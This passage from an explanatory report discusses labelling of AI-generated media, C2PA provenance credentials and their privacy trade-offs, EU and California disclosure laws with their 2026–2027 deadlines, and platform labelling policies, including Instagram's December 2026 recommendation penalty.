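Labeling some fakes can also make unlabeled ones more believable. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to only some of the false headlines they showed participants. Those participants rated the remaining false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

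Labelling more AI-made videos leaves fewer unlabelled fakes for people to fall for, but could make each of those fakes more believable. Suppose 40 of every 100 realistic videos on a platform are AI-made, and the platform labels half of those. Of the 80 videos without a label, 20 are AI-made, so a sensible viewer who knew these figures would put the chance that any one of them is AI-made at 25%, compared with 40% if nothing were labelled. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI-made videos, the chance would fall to about 6%.

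Signing genuine content might reduce this problem, as the verified headlines did. IPTC's guide lists *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. But more trust helps the public only if the news is trustworthy, and credentials do not show whether a report is accurate.

In a 2023 experiment with 595 people, Kevin Feng and colleagues found that provenance information often helped participants doubt deceptive images and videos, but incomplete or invalid credentials led some of them to disbelieve ones that were not deceptive. A platform that damages credentials by carelessly altering files could therefore make genuine photographs look suspicious.

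### The privacy objection

Credentials can include the exact place where someone took a photograph and details about that person. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) worry about where this information might end up. C2PA asks companies to let creators choose whether to take part, and its standard allows some sensitive details to be removed. But a company's product may not follow that guidance, and removed information may still be accessible in some cases. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that people could lose control of their personal information and that its system could help to suppress speech.

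C2PA removed personal identity from its core standard in January 2024. A month later, a separate group began work on a way for people and organisations to add their identity to Content Credentials. The group approved the first version that September.

IPTC says that nobody has to enter identifying information. A photographer in danger can prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then removes the original credentials and signs the picture itself. IPTC's guide quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz on the limits of this approach: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." IPTC also acknowledges in the guide that many tools don't yet properly support removing sensitive details.

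The two sides differ most over files without credentials. Kaye and Dixon warn that a lack of credentials can count against a file, while IPTC hopes that people will eventually treat it as a sign that the content may not be trustworthy. If they do, people could be less likely to believe a witness who has an old phone and no contacts at a news organisation. Everyone would then be under pressure to use a system that is officially voluntary.

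This objection is much weaker against marks on AI-made content, because a label only has to show that AI made the video, not who asked for it. A government can therefore require AI companies to mark their output without requiring photographers to identify themselves.

### What the law now requires

The European Union and California have both made some of these practices compulsory, after postponing their original deadlines.

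| Date | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of new generative AI systems | Mark AI-made audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: those who use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| 2 August 2026 | California: AI providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector |
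| 30 September 2026 | California: AI providers of any size | Comply with the state's amended rules |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: providers of systems already on the market before 2 August | Mark their output in the same way as new systems |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show whether AI made or altered the content, and let users inspect the data |

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes how they treat new and existing systems differently. According to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, the European Commission proposed a six-month delay for existing systems and the European Parliament wanted three months. They settled on four. The duty to disclose deepfakes took effect in August without a delay.

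California's rules for AI providers were due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators moved the date to match the EU's, according to the National Law Review. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes what providers had to do from August. Less than two months later, the state passed SB 1000, which took effect immediately and removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

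The EU's marking rule applies to the companies that make AI systems, so it covers the first step in getting a video to a viewer's phone. California's platform rules cover the later steps, where the Sora video lost its credentials. They apply to social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms* records that a 2025 amendment set the starting date for these rules. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must comply starting in 2028.

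Early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 AI providers in August 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven did not appear to have a public detector, though the law seemed to require one. Only one of the available detectors identified every test image from its own company's AI tool.

Weak penalties may be part of the reason. California can fine a provider $5,000 per violation and count each day separately, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. If a missing detector counted as one violation a day, a year without one would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The fines would be far larger if a court counted every unmarked image as a violation. Private citizens can't sue under the law, so its effect also depends on whether public officials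 enforce it.

### What platforms did as the deadlines approached

In 2026, YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it would move labels for realistic AI videos from the description to directly below the video, or onto the video itself for short clips. In May, it also began labeling such videos automatically when it detected AI that the creator had not disclosed. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). EBU, an association of public broadcasters, says Meta and TikTok were among the companies that introduced AI detectors around that summer.

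The timing suggests that the new laws mattered, but companies may also have responded to the growing number of realistic fakes. Indicator's study of detectors gives stronger evidence that the laws mattered. It found that some AI providers publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and EU laws took effect.

Instagram, which did worst in the second audit, made its largest change later. In May it had introduced a label for AI creators and said that using the label would not affect how widely it recommended their posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticised the company for relying too heavily on users to disclose their use of AI.

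On 2 December, the day the EU's extended deadline expired, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content without a label. It could also stop recommending the whole account of a repeat offender. Creators can make a post eligible again by adding a label or winning an appeal. Labelled posts face no such penalty (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*).

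No deadline in the EU or California required this penalty, so legal pressure can't fully explain it. The policy still leaves much of the labelling to creators. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, points out that stricter enforcement could also increase the number of genuine posts penalised by mistake. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, since it has failed to remove a lot of harmful AI content already on its platforms.

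The new rule does give creators a reason to disclose their use of AI. Suppose a creator would lose 10% of their audience by adding a label, because viewers distrust AI, and 80% by getting caught without one. Disclosing is then the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above one in eight. In the March audit, Instagram labelled only one in seven of Indicator's AI images, so at that rate creators would be only slightly better off disclosing. Creators who use tools that leave no marks would be better off not disclosing, unless Instagram can detect their posts in some other way.
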